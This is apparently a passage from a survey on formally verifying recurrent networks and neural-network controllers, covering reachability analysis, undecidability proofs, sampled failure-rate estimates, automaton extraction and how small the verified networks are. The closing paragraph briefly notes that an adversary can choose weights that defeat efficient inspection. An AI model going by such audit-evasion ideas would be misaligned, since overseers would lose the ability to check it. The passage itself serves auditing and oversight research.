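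An auditor can also use the same description to work backwards, by specifying an unsafe region and computing every starting state that leads into it at a given step. If the forward check fails, this gives examples of unsafe runs.

Zhang and Xu give no run times. Their proof also concerns two networks, one of which simulates the carts. To extend the proof to real carts, an auditor would need a bound on how far that network's behaviour can differ from the real carts' behaviour.

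### A controller in a loop

These problems can also arise when a controller is a feed-forward network with no memory of its own. The network reads the state of a device, outputs an action, and then reads the new state. The device carries information from one step to the next, so the whole system behaves like a recurrent network.

Tools for such loops, such as CORA, JuliaReach and NNV, compute sets that contain all the states the system can reach within a chosen time. According to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), early methods of this kind often greatly overestimated the reachable states.

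*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves that, without a time limit, the problem is undecidable even when the device only takes the controller's output as its next state. The result holds for controllers that are ReLU networks with three inputs, three outputs, six hidden layers and whole-number weights. No algorithm can decide, for every such controller, whether the system ever reaches a given target from a single known starting state.

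The proof uses two-counter machines, as in the section on state-space models. The state holds three numbers, which are the current line of the machine's program and the values of the machine's two counters. The controller has a block of units for each line except the last, which stops the machine. All the blocks run at every step. The block for the current line carries out that line's instruction, and the others copy the state. The network then adds up the results and subtracts the extra copies.

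For example, suppose line 0 adds 1 to the first counter, line 1 subtracts 1 from it, and line 2 stops. The system starts at (0, 0, 0). The first block returns (1, 1, 0), which means "go to line 1, first counter 1, second counter 0", and the second block copies (0, 0, 0). Subtracting one copy of the old state from the sum of the two outputs leaves (1, 1, 0). At the next step, the first block copies (1, 1, 0) and the second returns (2, 0, 0). Their sum is (3, 1, 0), and subtracting the old state (1, 1, 0) leaves (2, 0, 0), which is again correct. The machine has now reached its last line, where every block copies the state, so the state stops changing.

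Schilling and Zimmermann also show that a search can eventually confirm that a target is reachable, even if the system may start anywhere in a region. Their method represents real numbers as infinite strings of binary digits and uses Büchi automata, which are finite automata that read infinite strings. Every ReLU network has a Büchi automaton that reads an input and an output together and accepts the pair exactly when the network maps that input to that output. If an automaton can also describe the device, the algorithm combines the two to represent one trip around the loop, then two, and so on. After adding each trip, it checks whether any accepted pair goes from the starting region to the target.

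Bollig notes that this check takes time proportional to the size of the automaton, but the automaton can grow quickly as the algorithm adds trips. The method covers devices that switch among several linear rules, which can describe adaptive cruise control in cars. As with earlier reachability questions, the search may run forever if the target is unreachable.

### Estimating how often a network fails

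An agent's state depends on everything it has seen and done, and an auditor may want to know how often its history would lead it to a bad action. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) try to estimate this from the agent's possible states. They fix a situation, such as an agent standing next to an obstacle, and ask in what fraction of its possible states there it would choose to collide. Calculating this fraction exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula.

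Most combinations of numbers never occur as states in a real run. During training, the method therefore records which states the agent has in which situations, and it trains a classifier to recognise the possible ones. It then generates random states, discards those the classifier rejects, and tests the rest.

In their experiments, agents with GRU layers had to cross a grid without hitting obstacles. The table compares the estimates from a million random states with a slower method that bounds the network's behaviour and uses the same classifier:

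| Grid | GRU units | Slower method | Estimate | Claimed error (99% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.43% in 216 seconds | 1.42% | 1.0 points |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 seconds | 13.37% | 1.05 points |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | Not finished after 45 minutes | 0.79% | 2.61 points |

Each estimate took less than 0.03 seconds, not counting the time to train the classifier. Without the classifier, random testing on the smallest grid gave a failure rate of 23.87%, mostly from states that never occur. The researchers also tested pairs of agents, with up to 32 GRU units each, that push a box together. Their failure rates were below 2%.

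On the smallest grid, the slower method gave 1.44% with an exact list of the possible states, so the learned classifier seems to work well there. The claimed error of 2.61 points is harder to accept for the largest grid. The classifier is wrong 1.64% of the time on its validation data, and it kept 127,015 of the million random states. If it also misclassified 1.64% of the million, up to 16,400 of the states it kept could be impossible. That is 13% of them, much more than the claimed error. The proof adds the classifier's error rate directly to the sampling error without accounting for how few states the classifier keeps.

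Even a correct estimate of this kind provides different information from the other tools. A failure rate of 0.79%, plus or minus 2.61 percentage points, could mean no failures at all or a rate above 3%. Marzari and Marchesini acknowledge that very rare failures would require a very large number of samples. Their figure is also a share of possible states, which may differ from the share of real runs that go wrong, because an agent can visit some states far more often than others.

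### Analysing a simpler stand-in

If a network behaves like a small automaton, the auditor can analyse the automaton instead. Many extraction methods build on an algorithm by Dana Angluin that learns an automaton from the answers to two kinds of questions. The first is whether the network accepts a particular string, which the auditor can answer by running the network. The second is whether the automaton built so far accepts exactly the same strings as the network. As explained earlier, no algorithm can always answer the second question, even for an automaton with one state.

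Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav check approximately whether an automaton learned from a network accepts the same strings as the network. They divide the network's states into a few regions and treat each region as one state of a second automaton. They then run the network on any string that the two automata classify differently, and either correct the learned automaton if it is wrong or refine the regions if they are too coarse. With this method they found short strings that networks misclassified despite perfect scores on their test data.

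An auditor checking a specific claim can use a variant called property-directed verification. Suppose the claim is that the network never accepts a string containing "ab". The auditor first looks for such a string among those the automaton accepts, which is quick. If one exists, the auditor runs the network on it. If the network also accepts the string, the claim is false. Otherwise, the automaton is wrong about that string, and the learning continues.

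If the automaton accepts no such string, the auditor still has to compare it with the network, usually on random strings. If they agree on 10,000 independent samples, then with 99% confidence they disagree on less than 0.05% of strings drawn the same way. The network could still accept a forbidden string that the sampling almost never produces. For this reason, as Ryou and colleagues note, a statistical version of Angluin's algorithm can find counterexamples but can't give a deterministic guarantee.

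For some networks, an auditor can prove that the stand-in is correct. Consider a one-unit network that reads 0s and 1s and starts at h = −1:

h_t = tanh(3h_{t-1} + 6x_t)

It seems to remember whether it has read a 1. The corresponding automaton has two states, "no" and "yes". Match "no" with values of h from −1 to −0.9 and "yes" with values from 0.9 to 1. Four checks, one for each state and symbol, are enough:

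- From "no", reading 0 gives a value between −0.996 and −0.991, which is still "no".
- From "no", reading 1 gives a value between 0.995 and 0.998, which is "yes".
- From "yes", reading 0 gives a value between 0.991 and 0.996, which is still "yes".
- From "yes", reading 1 gives a value above 0.999, which is still "yes".

This proves that the network and the automaton agree on strings of every length. The two intervals together form an invariant. The new values stay well inside the intervals, so small rounding errors don't affect the proof. For a larger network, each check would involve only a single step, which the tools in this section can handle if the network isn't too big.

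The hard part is finding the regions. Marzari and Marchesini point out that methods that extract automata from agents by dividing up the state space scale exponentially with the number of units. Dividing each unit's range into ten intervals gives a 12-unit network 10^12 regions. In Oliva and Lago-Fernández's experiments, training with noise made states cluster, which might make suitable regions easier to find.

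A short program can describe some networks that a small automaton can't, such as a network that counts. In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks on 62 simple algorithmic tasks. Their method converts each network's states into whole numbers or bits and searches for short formulas that reproduce the updates. It produced a working program for only 32 of the tasks, even though the researchers had chosen tasks that a small network could learn. Passing tests also doesn't prove that a program is equivalent to the network. For that, an auditor would again need an invariant that relates the program's variables to the network's state.

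### How large the verified networks are

The experiments with published sizes cover very small networks by current standards:

| Work | Network | Steps covered | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacoby and colleagues | About 220 units, few with memory | 2 to 20 | Median 5.4 seconds | Proofs for 67% of questions |
| Zhang and Xu | 12 memory units | Up to the fifth | None given | Exact reachable sets |
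| Marzari and Marchesini | GRUs with 4 to 32 units | One decision after any possible past | Under 0.05 seconds | Estimated failure rates |

The largest of the speaker-recognition networks has roughly 5,700 weights, while the test-time training models in an earlier section have up to 1.3 billion, about 230,000 times as many. The length of the runs is another obstacle, since a language model may process thousands of tokens. For a contraction with a factor of 0.9, checking 66 steps was enough to cover inputs of any length, but that is still more than three times the longest run in the main experiment by Jacoby and colleagues.

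The difficulty of verification also depends on the claim. The claim "no change of up to 0.01 alters the label" restricts the input to a small box, in which many units are always on or always off. The claim "no prompt leads to a forbidden answer" covers every possible input, which leaves far more units unstable. An auditor also has to define "forbidden" precisely enough for a verifier to use before checking that claim.

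The difficulty of proving a property depends more on the number of unstable units than on the network's size, and a developer can train a network to have few of them. The networks in these experiments came from ordinary training, with nobody trying to mislead the auditor. An adversary can choose weights that make efficient inspection fail even where the question is decidable.
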